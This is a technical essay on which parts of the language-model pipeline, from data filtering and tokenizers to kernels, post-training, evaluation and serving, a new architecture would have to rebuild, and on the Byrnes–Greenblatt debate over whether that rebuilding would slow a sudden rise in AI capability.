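# What a new AI architecture would have to rebuild besides compute

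## How a language model is built and served, and what can change

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. The model's architecture is the design of that computation, which covers its layers, how they connect, and how it reads input and produces output. The transformer has been the dominant architecture since 2017. It uses an operation called attention, which lets each piece of text draw on all the pieces before it.

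Building and serving a transformer takes many chips. It also takes filtered text, a vocabulary, tuned settings, GPU code, practice tasks, tests, serving software and people who know how to use them. Engineers have spent years fitting these things to the transformer. Anyone replacing it can reuse some of them but has to rebuild others, depending on how much the new design differs.

### From raw text to an answer

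Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so the clearest example is an open one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights).

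The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. To decide how much of each kind of text to use, the team trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula that predicted test performance from the mixture. The final dataset, which also includes scientific papers, code and mathematics, holds about 5.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. The small models had the same transformer architecture as the large ones, so the choice of text also depended partly on the architecture.

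A tokenizer cuts the text into those tokens and gives each an ID number from a fixed vocabulary, which an algorithm such as byte-pair encoding has already built from common character sequences. The Olmo team reused its previous model's tokenizer, which derives from one of OpenAI's, so a vocabulary can stay in use longer than the model it was built for.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in the dataset, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Ettinger and colleagues used a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the smaller model and, counterintuitively, twice that for the larger one, partly offset by a batch of 8 million tokens per update instead of 4 million. Pretraining yields the weights, a list of settings like these, and GPU code, which includes kernels, small programs that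 each run one operation on a GPU. The best known is FlashAttention, which computes attention. With these kernels, training ran at about 43% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed for the smaller model and 41% for the larger. Two shorter training stages followed, one on selected high-quality text and worked tasks, the other on long documents.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions until it has been post-trained. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team trained first on example answers with the working written out, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer (preference tuning), and finally by reinforcement learning (RL), largely on problems whose solutions a program can check. Preference tuning and RL both use the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer. This is easy to compute for a model that writes left to right, because it is the product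 of the token probabilities. The artefacts here are the example answers, the pairs, and the problems with their checkers. The problems, the checkers and the program that runs them make up an RL environment. Post-training also adds more settings, which the team found by running each stage several times because, it reports, the theory is less developed than for pretraining.

Tests guide all of these decisions. The team assembled a suite of 43 tasks for the pretrained model, using 23,000 scores from 70 outside models to work out which tests measure the same thing. Small models score no better than chance on many tasks, so for small-scale experiments the team measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, scaled by the answer's length in bytes. The suite therefore includes knowledge of which measurements are informative at each model size, as well as the questions themselves.

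Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, with 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. These figures are for running a finished recipe, which the team had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Its engineers presumably learned some things during that development that they never wrote down.

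The last step is serving, in which an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs the finished model for many users at once. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of a request into prefill, in which the model processes the user's text, and decode, in which it writes the answer one token at a time. To save work in prefill, the engine can reuse what it computed for an earlier request that began with the same text (prefix caching). In decode, a lightweight drafter can propose several tokens that the full model checks in a single pass (speculative decoding).

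### Two ways to store earlier text

Attention computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. With $q$ for the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the keys and values, and $d$ for the length of the vectors, *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) gives the operation as

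$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})\; v_i}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Generating each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Recomputing them would take far too much computation, so the engine stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates its size for Llama-3-70B, a transformer from Meta with 80 layers. Each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made of 128 two-byte numbers, for a total of 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB.

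Linear attention avoids the growth by a change to the formula. Replace the exponential with a plain product, $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k_i)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed function. The query then moves outside the sum, and what remains inside is a running total that the model can update token by token. In the notation of *HYPIC* (2026), a paper on serving such models:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\, v_i^{\top}$$

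The recurrent state $S$ is a matrix whose size depends on the length of the vectors, not the length of the text. Newer variants, such as Gated DeltaNet, also fade the old contents and erase what the state held under a similar key before writing the new value. State-space models such as Mamba-2 fit the same general form.

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has both stores, which makes the comparison easy. It is a hybrid: 8 of its 32 layers use attention and 24 use Gated DeltaNet. Chen and colleagues put its KV cache at 32 KiB per token and its recurrent state at 50.25 MiB in total. Multiplying out:

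| Length of text | KV cache (8 layers) | Recurrent state (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 31 MiB | 50 MiB |
| 10,000 tokens | 313 MiB | 50 MiB |
| 100,000 tokens | 3,125 MiB | 50 MiB |

Below about 1,600 tokens the fixed state is actually the larger of the two.

A state of fixed size cannot hold everything, however, and models that rely on one alone do badly at copying and at looking up exact details. Most designs therefore keep some attention layers. A recurrent state is also hard to rewind. If two requests share their first 350 tokens, the engine can cut the earlier request's KV cache back to 350 entries, but the recurrent state has already mixed in everything that came later. Unless the engine saved a copy at token 350, it must start from an older copy, say from token 300, and reprocess tokens 301 to 350.

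### Four kinds of change

The four kinds of new architecture below depart from the transformer in different ways, and are ordered roughly from most to least similar to it. The middle two could be swapped, because diffusion models keep the vocabulary but don't generate text left to right, while byte models do the reverse.

A model with a *changed sequence layer* replaces some or all of its attention but still predicts the next token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 design and replaced attention with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. The new layers take the same queries, keys and values as input, so they can directly replace the old ones. The team kept most of the training settings and adjusted the number and size of the attention heads (the parallel units within a layer) to keep the parameter count about the same. Kimi K3, a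 much larger hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers, of which 69 are linear, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

A *changed generation order* means that the model no longer writes left to right. Google released an experimental model that works this way, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. According to Google's *DiffusionGemma* developer guide, the model starts from a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them at once over several passes, and each position can draw on every other. When the block has settled, the model commits it to the KV cache and starts on the next. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports an average of around 20 tokens per pass. In Google's own benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, the model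 runs about three and a half times as fast as a Gemma 4 model of the same size but scores lower on every quality test.

Other diffusion models, including those in *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), start from blanks instead of random tokens. The paper points out that an ordinary left-to-right model is the special case in which the block is one token long, which makes the two kinds of model look more alike. But it also notes that the probability of a whole answer, which is easy to compute for a left-to-right model, is intractable for a diffusion model.

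A *changed input unit* removes the fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers usually work with 30,000 to 300,000 tokens, while the bytes in which computers store text have only 256 possible values. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads bytes directly. Byte sequences are at least four times as long as token sequences, so a small network first groups the bytes into patches. A large transformer, taken from Olmo 3, processes the patches, and another small network uses the result to predict the next byte. Bolmo still relies partly on the old vocabulary, because its byte representations draw on Olmo 3's token representations. The H-Net model in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) learns how to divide the text during training.

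A *changed learning process* alters when a model learns or what it learns from. Today, a model's weights change during training and stay fixed in use, a practice *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) calls "train then deploy". In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps training by next-token prediction on whatever text a user supplies, and so compresses that text into its weights. It is debatable how large a departure this is. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, counts it as continual learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because the knowledge does not outlast the text it came from. On that view, the changing weights are similar to a recurrent state, and a model that kept what it learned from one user or one week to the next would be a much bigger step.

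Designs further from current practice would not learn mainly by imitating human text. Reinforcement learning in post-training is not imitation either, but it normally starts from a model already trained to imitate trillions of tokens. A general system that skipped this imitation training, such as the brain-like AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes anticipates, is hypothetical, and claims about what it would need are conjecture.

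### What each input assumes

Production systems depend on the design of a model's layers in more places than a teaching library does. In the teaching library described in *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), attention is a single line of the layer's definition, and a user can replace it without changing the data pipeline, the optimizer or the trainer. For production systems, Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, about a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, lists reinforcement learning at scale, low-precision arithmetic, prefix caching, speculative decoding, and tests good enough to reveal what is lost with a form of attention that uses less compute.

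For each input, the table lists its main assumption about the model and the feature of each new design relevant to that assumption. The last column covers test-time training. A column for the hypothetical designs would be mostly blank.

| Input | What it assumes about the model | Changed sequence layer | Changed generation order | Changed input unit | Changed learning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
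| Text collection | Learns by predicting human text | Predicts the next token | Restores blanked or scrambled tokens | Predicts the next byte | Also trains on text it meets in use |
| Tokenizer | Reads and writes a fixed vocabulary | Same vocabulary | Same vocabulary, sometimes with a blank added | Bytes or learned chunks | Same vocabulary |
| Training settings | Responds to learning rate and batch size as earlier models did | Adds gates and a state size | Adds a block size and a noise schedule | Adds small networks and a patch length | Adds settings for learning in use |
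| GPU code | Spends its time on attention to earlier tokens and large matrix products | Updates a running state | Attends in both directions within a block | Handles patches of uneven length | Updates weights while answering |
| Post-training recipes | Produces a probability for each next token, hence for a whole answer | Produces it | Has no cheap exact probability for a whole answer | Produces one for each next byte | Produces it from weights that shift |
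| RL environments and reward models | Takes in a task as text and returns text to score | Same exchange | Same exchange, written in blocks | Same exchange, in bytes | May change during the task |
| Evaluations | Stays the same after the test; some tests also need the probability of a given answer | Fixed weights, exact probability | Fixed weights, approximate probability | Fixed weights, probability by byte | Weights depend on what it has read |
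| Serving software | Has a KV cache that can be cut at any token, and weights that all users share | State cannot be cut back | Adds to the cache a block at a time | Caches patches, outputs bytes | Some weights differ for each text |
| Know-how | Fails in familiar ways | Rounding errors build up in the state | Commits to tokens too early | Puts patch boundaries in bad places | Learns the wrong thing from a text |

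## The dispute over whether rebuilding would slow a new architecture

One argument about how suddenly AI could improve depends on how much a new architecture would have to rebuild. Companies already own data centres big enough to train today's models. If someone discovered a design that needed a tenth, or a thousandth, of the arithmetic to reach the same ability, anyone who ran it in an existing data centre could train something far beyond current models without waiting for new chips. Capability would rise smoothly only if the new design also needed something that is slow to supply, which might be code, settings, training recipes or practice environments.

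Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is betting that there is an undiscovered architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded it. Marcus quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*.

Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), argues that compute won't be what slows a new architecture. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says most of that time went on scaling up, "and we've already scaled up". He expects companies to leave alternatives alone while language models keep improving, then to spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes where it stopped rather than jumping ahead. His own list of landmarks dates reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn text predictors into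 chatbots, to 2022 and extended reasoning to 2024, which suggests that scaling wasn't the only thing that took time. A few months may be enough if a new architecture can use those methods unchanged, but may be too short if it needs its own versions.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden rise

Steven Byrnes defends a much more extreme position in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from an AI that learns roughly as he thinks the human cortex does, not from language models, which learn by imitating text. By superintelligence he means a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He cites the brain as evidence that a fairly simple learning algorithm can do this, since its design fits in the genome and people invented both farming and computers without any change to that design. He guesses that training a human-level system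 from scratch would take something like one gaming GPU, or a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022.

Byrnes thinks that once the new approach does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it the rest of the way. He contrasts this with the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, which he reads as requiring millions of person-years. He says the remaining research would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run might pass both thresholds.

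These numbers depend heavily on when Byrnes starts counting. A language model becomes useful early because it gets human knowledge by imitating people. A system that doesn't imitate people has to build up its knowledge itself, and Byrnes expects it to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing itself, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to get well past it. Most of the research therefore happens before he starts counting, which is also why he wants safety work to begin before the approach looks relevant.

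Byrnes then considers the objection that if extra speed, size or copying were an easy way to make these systems more capable, people would use it early to make up for other weaknesses, leaving no sudden gain at human level. He replies that this can't be true of every ingredient. For the rise to be slow, some bottleneck must let the new approach do impressive things on the way to general intelligence but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. In a footnote he allows that the bottleneck might be 10,000 small things, though he considers this unlikely if the core of intelligence is simple.

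Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Tooling seems similar to Byrnes's 10,000 small things. Training might be slow at first, but he expects researchers to fix that early, because nobody would wait for a year-long run when a few months of work on the code would shorten it. He also notes that getting from the first language models to GPT-4 involved training many experts in parallelization and hardware acceleration, a step the next approach can skip. However, those experts have worked largely with transformers, and nobody knows how much of their experience would help with an algorithm like the cortex's.

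Tooling answers Byrnes's challenge only if a powerful system needs it and a striking small demonstration doesn't. If a design needs a tool before it can impress anyone, building that tool delays the design's arrival but doesn't slow its rise afterwards. Code that spreads training over thousands of chips would qualify, but Byrnes expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, which wouldn't require such code. So the answer works only if powerful systems first appear at large scale.

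### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks a new architecture would face delays. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a weaker and less efficient version of the new approach will come first. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He proposes that the bottleneck is the time algorithms take to improve from needing, say, 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to needing about the same amount. Chip supply may also slow progress during that period.

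Greenblatt also expects people to combine early versions with language models, or to train them on human text even though brains don't learn that way, because this would give useful results sooner. The new approach would then join existing trends instead of appearing suddenly. In response to the claim about a simple core, he thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, yet developing one still took many years of research. He also disagrees that AlphaZero shows the last step is trivial. He estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute, if developers adapt the program properly to each level.

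Another commenter argues that evolution improves things by small steps, so each component of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it appeared. If there are 20 such components, researchers might find a few, build something impressive, and then need years to find the others.

Byrnes answers that a partial version may well exist but won't do anything language models can't already do until the work is almost complete. He thinks imitation would get in the way, because a language model learns to repeat a claim instead of asking what it means, as a person who didn't understand it would. Greenblatt responds that the question is whether developers can make some use of human data, not whether the brain's own algorithm could.

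I find it hard to see how either could settle this without knowing what the algorithm is.

Extending this exchange to tooling is an inference that neither Byrnes nor Greenblatt has endorsed, since neither was arguing about kernels, serving software or practice environments. If the exchange does extend to tooling, a first implementation with slow code is one of Greenblatt's weaker versions, because it runs the same algorithm but gets less out of each chip. Changed sequence layers already fit Greenblatt's view, since Olmo Hybrid and Kimi K3 mix the new layers with ordinary attention. There is no comparable example for the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

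### Where past gains came from

During the exchange, Byrnes asked what people now do differently that lets them train the same model with less compute. He later published an answer, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which sorts the improvements into five categories. He says he has no experience training language models, and his numbers are guesses informed by other people's work.

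| Category | Examples | Byrnes's guess at the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Better optimizers; using only part of the network for each token | Up to about 10× since 2018, beyond the transformer itself |
| Long context | Smaller KV caches | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Optimizations | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic, dividing work among chips | About 20× over a slapdash start |
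| Data | Better filtering, expert-written examples, training on a larger model's output | No general figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Preference tuning, reasoning, images, tools | Not applicable |

The third row is the most relevant to rebuilding. Byrnes thinks that even many months in, after engineers have made the easy fixes, perhaps a 3× improvement remains. The possible gain is limited because a chip can't exceed 100% utilization. One commenter objected that published training runs have stayed between about 30% and 55% of peak speed since 2019. But those runs used code that engineers had already tuned, so the figures don't measure how badly a slapdash version performs. Another commenter doubted even 10×, since most of a transformer consists of large matrix products, which GPUs handle well. A new architecture without that advantage could start at much lower utilization.

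As a check on his categories, Byrnes looks at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open project for training a language model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, against roughly $43,000 for OpenAI's original in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the saving of about 600× might break down as

$$6\;(\text{cheaper hardware}) \times 5\;(\text{learning algorithm}) \times 2.5\;(\text{optimizations}) \times 8\;(\text{data}) = 600$$

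He chose the factors to show that his account is plausible and didn't measure them separately, but they give a rough idea of how much improvement a changed sequence layer would have to regain. It could use the same chips and text, so most of the 6 and the 8 should carry over. That leaves a factor of at most 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 to regain, and probably less, because a better optimizer may also work for the new design.

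Later work supports attributing a large share of progress to data. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared the effect of newer model recipes with that of newer datasets. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality and a few algorithmic changes may explain much of the progress that researchers had attributed to a long series of inventions.

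Byrnes cares about this because of an older disagreement over how quickly machine learning methods become efficient. Some people think that researchers working on a problem soon get close to the best efficiency their hardware and data allow. Others expect thousands of person-years of further work to improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view, though he calls the analogy between them and his brain-like system weak evidence. He expects his system to improve even faster because it would need little compute per experiment and no large text collection.

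He associates the first school with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly get close to the state of the art in three years. That is only 60 person-years of work, but the students would start with 2017's software tools, hardware and data, so the estimate is little guide to how long it takes to make the tools.

### Gains that grow with scale

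Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure where the gains came from. They trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, all below 30 million parameters, and compared how much arithmetic each needed to reach the same prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gives about 77× at 2017 compute levels and 352× at 2023 levels, although the early transformer in the 2023 comparison also follows a poor rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

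Altman hopes for a gain as big as that of transformers over LSTMs, but the size of that gain depends on scale. It might be 8× in a small experiment and hundreds of times in a large data centre. The larger figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny models to runs of about 10²² arithmetic operations, and small errors in the slope of the trend would change it a lot.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of their estimated progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to transformers and the 2022 correction of that rule for dividing compute. The total is 3,360× over an LSTM at 2023 scale.

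This supports both sides of the dispute over a sudden rise. A good design may look only slightly better in a small laboratory than the one it replaces, or even worse, so its inventors may struggle to persuade anyone to pay for a large run. But a company that does pay gets the large-scale gain at once, because the data centre already exists.

The paper also contains a candidate for Byrnes's missing bottleneck. Working out how best to scale transformers took years, and Gundlach and colleagues think that doing the same for another architecture "might require similar effort". They say this when discussing the limits of their LSTM experiments, and they did not measure it. But their results do suggest why old settings might not transfer cleanly, since how much a component helps depends on what surrounds it. Multiplying the separate gains from the components they tested predicts a 21.7× improvement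 over the LSTM, but the components together gave only 7.9×.

### When slow code cancels a saving

Gundlach and colleagues count arithmetic operations. A company pays for time on chips, and that also depends on utilization. Training time is the number of operations divided by the speed the chips actually achieve, which is their peak speed times utilization. On the same chips, then,

$$\text{net advantage} = \text{saving in arithmetic} \times \frac{\text{new utilization}}{\text{old utilization}}$$

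The table shows the net advantage of a new design at three levels of utilization, compared with a transformer at 40% utilization, which is close to what the Olmo 3 team achieved. The 2% column treats Byrnes's 20× factor for a slapdash start as if it came entirely from utilization. All the values are illustrative.

| Saving in arithmetic | New design at 2% | New design at 10% | New design at 40% |
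|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.15× | 0.75× | 3× |
| 10× | 0.5× | 2.5× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 50× | 250× | 1,000× |

At 10% utilization, a design that saves 3× in arithmetic is slower to train than the transformer, so a company might reasonably drop it. A 10× saving would still make training 2.5× faster, and a 1,000× saving would make it 250× faster. Bad code can therefore hide a moderate improvement, but not one as large as Byrnes expects.

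Slow code delays part of a new architecture's gain. If engineers later raise utilization from 10% to 40%, the design gets four times as much computation from the same chips, with no new idea. Capability is therefore lower at first and rises more later, and how abruptly it rises depends on how quickly the engineers work.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

Rebuilding also takes calendar time, and adding up the tasks overstates it. Suppose that writing kernels takes 3 months, finding training settings 4, post-training 2 and serving software 3. That is 12 months of tasks. But the serving team can start as soon as the kernels exist and work alongside the others. The longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, the critical path, is

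$$3\;(\text{kernels}) + 4\;(\text{settings}) + 2\;(\text{post-training}) = 9 \text{ months}$$

Serving is ready after 6 months, so speeding it up saves no time. If coding agents halved the time for both kernels and serving, the project would take 1.5 + 4 + 2 = 7.5 months. Halving the time for the training settings search instead would reduce the total to 7 months. That search may be harder to speed up because it involves waiting for training runs to finish.

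These durations are invented, but they can be compared with Byrnes's estimates. With ten people on each task, the project takes 10 person-years, well within his range of 0 to 30, and nine months is well within the two years he allows. Rebuilding on this scale would rule out only the bottom of his range. The top would be too low only if some step on the critical path took years.

Even with a long critical path, the rise is gradual only if half-finished tools already produce models worth using. If the new design does nothing useful until the last tool is ready, nine months of rebuilding just delays the same jump by nine months.

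## Text collections, data filtering and tokenizers

Text isn't tied to an architecture, so a new architecture could start with the collections that companies use today. However, developers choose the text partly by testing it on small transformers. A different architecture might do better with different text, so developers might have to repeat the selection.

### From web pages to a training mixture

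For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, running to the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text from each page's HTML. They then removed 84.6% of the documents using simple rules and a small classifier that picked out English.

Most of the remaining documents were duplicates. The team first compared a short fingerprint of each document and deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the total. It then deleted near-copies, such as the same article under different headers, which made up 23% of what remained. Finally, it deleted long passages that appeared in many otherwise different documents, which removed 14% of the text. That left 36.5 trillion bytes, or about 8.1 trillion tokens. Duplicates are just as common in newer collections. In *CuraWeb* (2026), deleting exact copies after only text extraction and a language filter reduces 184.9 billion documents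 to 41.4 billion.

The Olmo team then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. It used fastText, a simple method that looks mainly at which words and short phrases appear in a document. The team trained the quality classifier on good examples, including conversations with chatbots and clear answers to questions, and used ordinary web text as the bad examples.

None of these steps uses the model that will learn from the text. Some developers do filter with transformers. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models to score each document for accuracy, coherence and other qualities, but the scores are equally usable for any architecture. Olmo 3's filters are indirectly linked to transformers because they closely follow those of DCLM, an earlier open project that compared filters by training transformers on the filtered text.

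A team with a new architecture could skip most of the work of collecting and filtering text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined four public collections into about 450 billion tokens and relied on the filtering that others had already done. It added only three light filters, one of which removes empty documents.

| Step | Result for Olmo 3 | Dependence on architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion documents | None |
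| Simple rules and language filter | 38.8 billion documents | Indirect, through earlier tests on transformers |
| Removing duplicates | 9.7 billion documents | None |
| Topic and quality scores | 480 groups of documents | Indirect, through earlier tests on transformers |
| Mixture weights | Share of each kind of text | Direct, because small transformers determine them |
| Repeating the best text | Up to 7 copies | Direct, because the useful number of copies depends on how the model learns |

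### Choosing the mixture with small models

The Olmo team trained each of its 30-million-parameter test models on 3 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, it used five models for each category of text. It fitted a separate formula to predict performance on each test task, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. This mixture had far more text about science and software than the web does. Models with a billion parameters did better on average when trained on it, but worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

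The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that using small models to search for a data mixture works best when they are as similar as possible to the final model, so developers who replace the main architecture have to retrain the small models and search again.

The cost of doing so is low. With 24 categories, the search needs about 120 small models. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is

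$$120 \times 6 \times (3 \times 10^7) \times (3 \times 10^9) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{19}$$

Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 3,800 times as much. The team actually ran three rounds of searching and tested larger models, but even several times the smaller figure would be a small part of the project's compute. The small models can train in parallel, so the search needn't take long.

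Choosing training data with small models only works if they are a good guide to large ones. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) explicitly assumes that mixtures rank about the same at different scales. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) offers some support, since text selected with smaller models greatly improved a 760-million-parameter model compared with random text. But *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) treats the best mixture as dependent on model size.

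*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that dataset rankings can flip when the learning rate changes, and that very small learning rates keep rankings more consistent between small and large models. A team that hasn't yet found good training settings for a new architecture could easily conclude that it needs different text when it really needs a different learning rate.

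### Whether other architectures favour the same text

The closest thing to a test comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared transformers with Mamba, a state-space model, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models at various points in training. For each version they measured the prediction error, or loss, on general text and on test questions. The two were related by

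$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that a model could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ determine the shape of the curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing from a transformer to Mamba barely moved it, and neither did changing the tokenizer.

This suggests that if a transformer answers questions better when trained on one dataset than on another, at the same loss on general text, Mamba probably will too. But it doesn't show how fast each architecture reaches a given loss on each dataset. Mamba might learn unusually slowly from the dataset that gives better answers at the same loss, and then a developer with a fixed budget would prefer the other one. The models the team trained itself were also small, at around 420 million parameters.

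A direct test would use something like DataDecide, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes. It has 25 text collections, with small models and a billion-parameter model trained on each. The measure is decision accuracy, the fraction of the 300 pairs of collections for which the collection that produces the better small model also produces the better large one. Someone could train Mamba models on the same collections and check how often the collection that is better for transformers is also better for Mamba.

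In practice, developers reuse data mixtures and get good results. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on a mixture that the Olmo team had chosen using small transformers. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. Some of that saving may come from the data, because the hybrid used an improved mixture made for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, while the 7-billion-parameter baseline used an older one. However, early runs on the older mixture showed similar trends. The hybrid was slightly worse at code after pretraining but caught up in the next stage. A mixture chosen using small hybrids might have prevented this temporary weakness.

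Comparisons can also depend on how long training lasts, and a short run can make an architecture or its training text look much worse than it is. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compares models with 8 billion parameters. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer on MMLU when both were given five worked examples in the prompt. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap was 1.37 points.

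### Tokenizers

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring units. Suppose a tiny text contains "rain" five times, "said" four times, "train" three times and "trail" twice. The algorithm starts with single letters and counts the pairs.

| Step | Most common pair | Count | "rain" | "said" | "train" | "trail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
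| Start | | | r a i n | s a i d | t r a i n | t r a i l |
| 1 | a + i | 14 | r ai n | s ai d | t r ai n | t r ai l |
| 2 | r + ai | 10 | rai n | s ai d | t rai n | t rai l |
| 3 | rai + n | 8 | rain | s ai d | t rain | t rai l |

Three merges shorten the text from 61 units to 29. The tokenizer can also handle words it hasn't seen, splitting "drain" into "d" and "rain". Real tokenizers usually start with bytes and make tens of thousands of merges.

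The algorithm that builds the vocabulary works only by counting, so it doesn't matter what kind of model will use the result. Models with a changed sequence layer therefore keep existing tokenizers. Mamba uses the vocabulary of GPT-NeoX, an older transformer, so *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) could reuse identical test data for both kinds of model.

Models that read bytes don't need a tokenizer, but their sequences are about four times as long. Full attention compares every position with every earlier one, so it would make about sixteen times as many comparisons. A recurrent layer would need only about four times as much work, which makes raw bytes more practical for state-space models.

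Byte Latent Transformer, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, groups bytes into patches according to how predictable they are. A small model, trained beforehand, predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins where its prediction is very uncertain, often at the start of a word. Predictable stretches go into longer patches, so the large transformer uses less computation on them. In tests with up to 8 billion parameters, the design matched Llama 3 models trained with the same compute. Its patches could average 8 bytes, compared with about 4.4 for a Llama 3 token, which cut the computation needed to generate text by up to half.

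H-Net divides text into chunks without a separate model. It compares its internal representations of neighbouring bytes, which it learns along with everything else, and tends to start a new chunk where they differ strongly. With the same data and compute, it did better than a transformer that used byte-pair encoding. A version with two levels of chunks matched a transformer twice its size. The gains were larger for Chinese, code and DNA, where the usual ways of splitting text work less well. These models had only around a billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the advantage would hold in a much larger one.

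Neither design needs a new text collection, because computers already store text as bytes. Developers only have to prepare the files again and measure loss per byte when they compare the result with a token model. Removing the tokenizer saves little time, because tokenizers are quick to build. Training the networks that replace it is probably harder.

### Repeating limited text

Models usually see most of their training text once. According to earlier work cited in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), left-to-right models can train on the same text up to four times and do almost as well as with fresh text. With many more passes, they start to memorize the text and predict new text less accurately.

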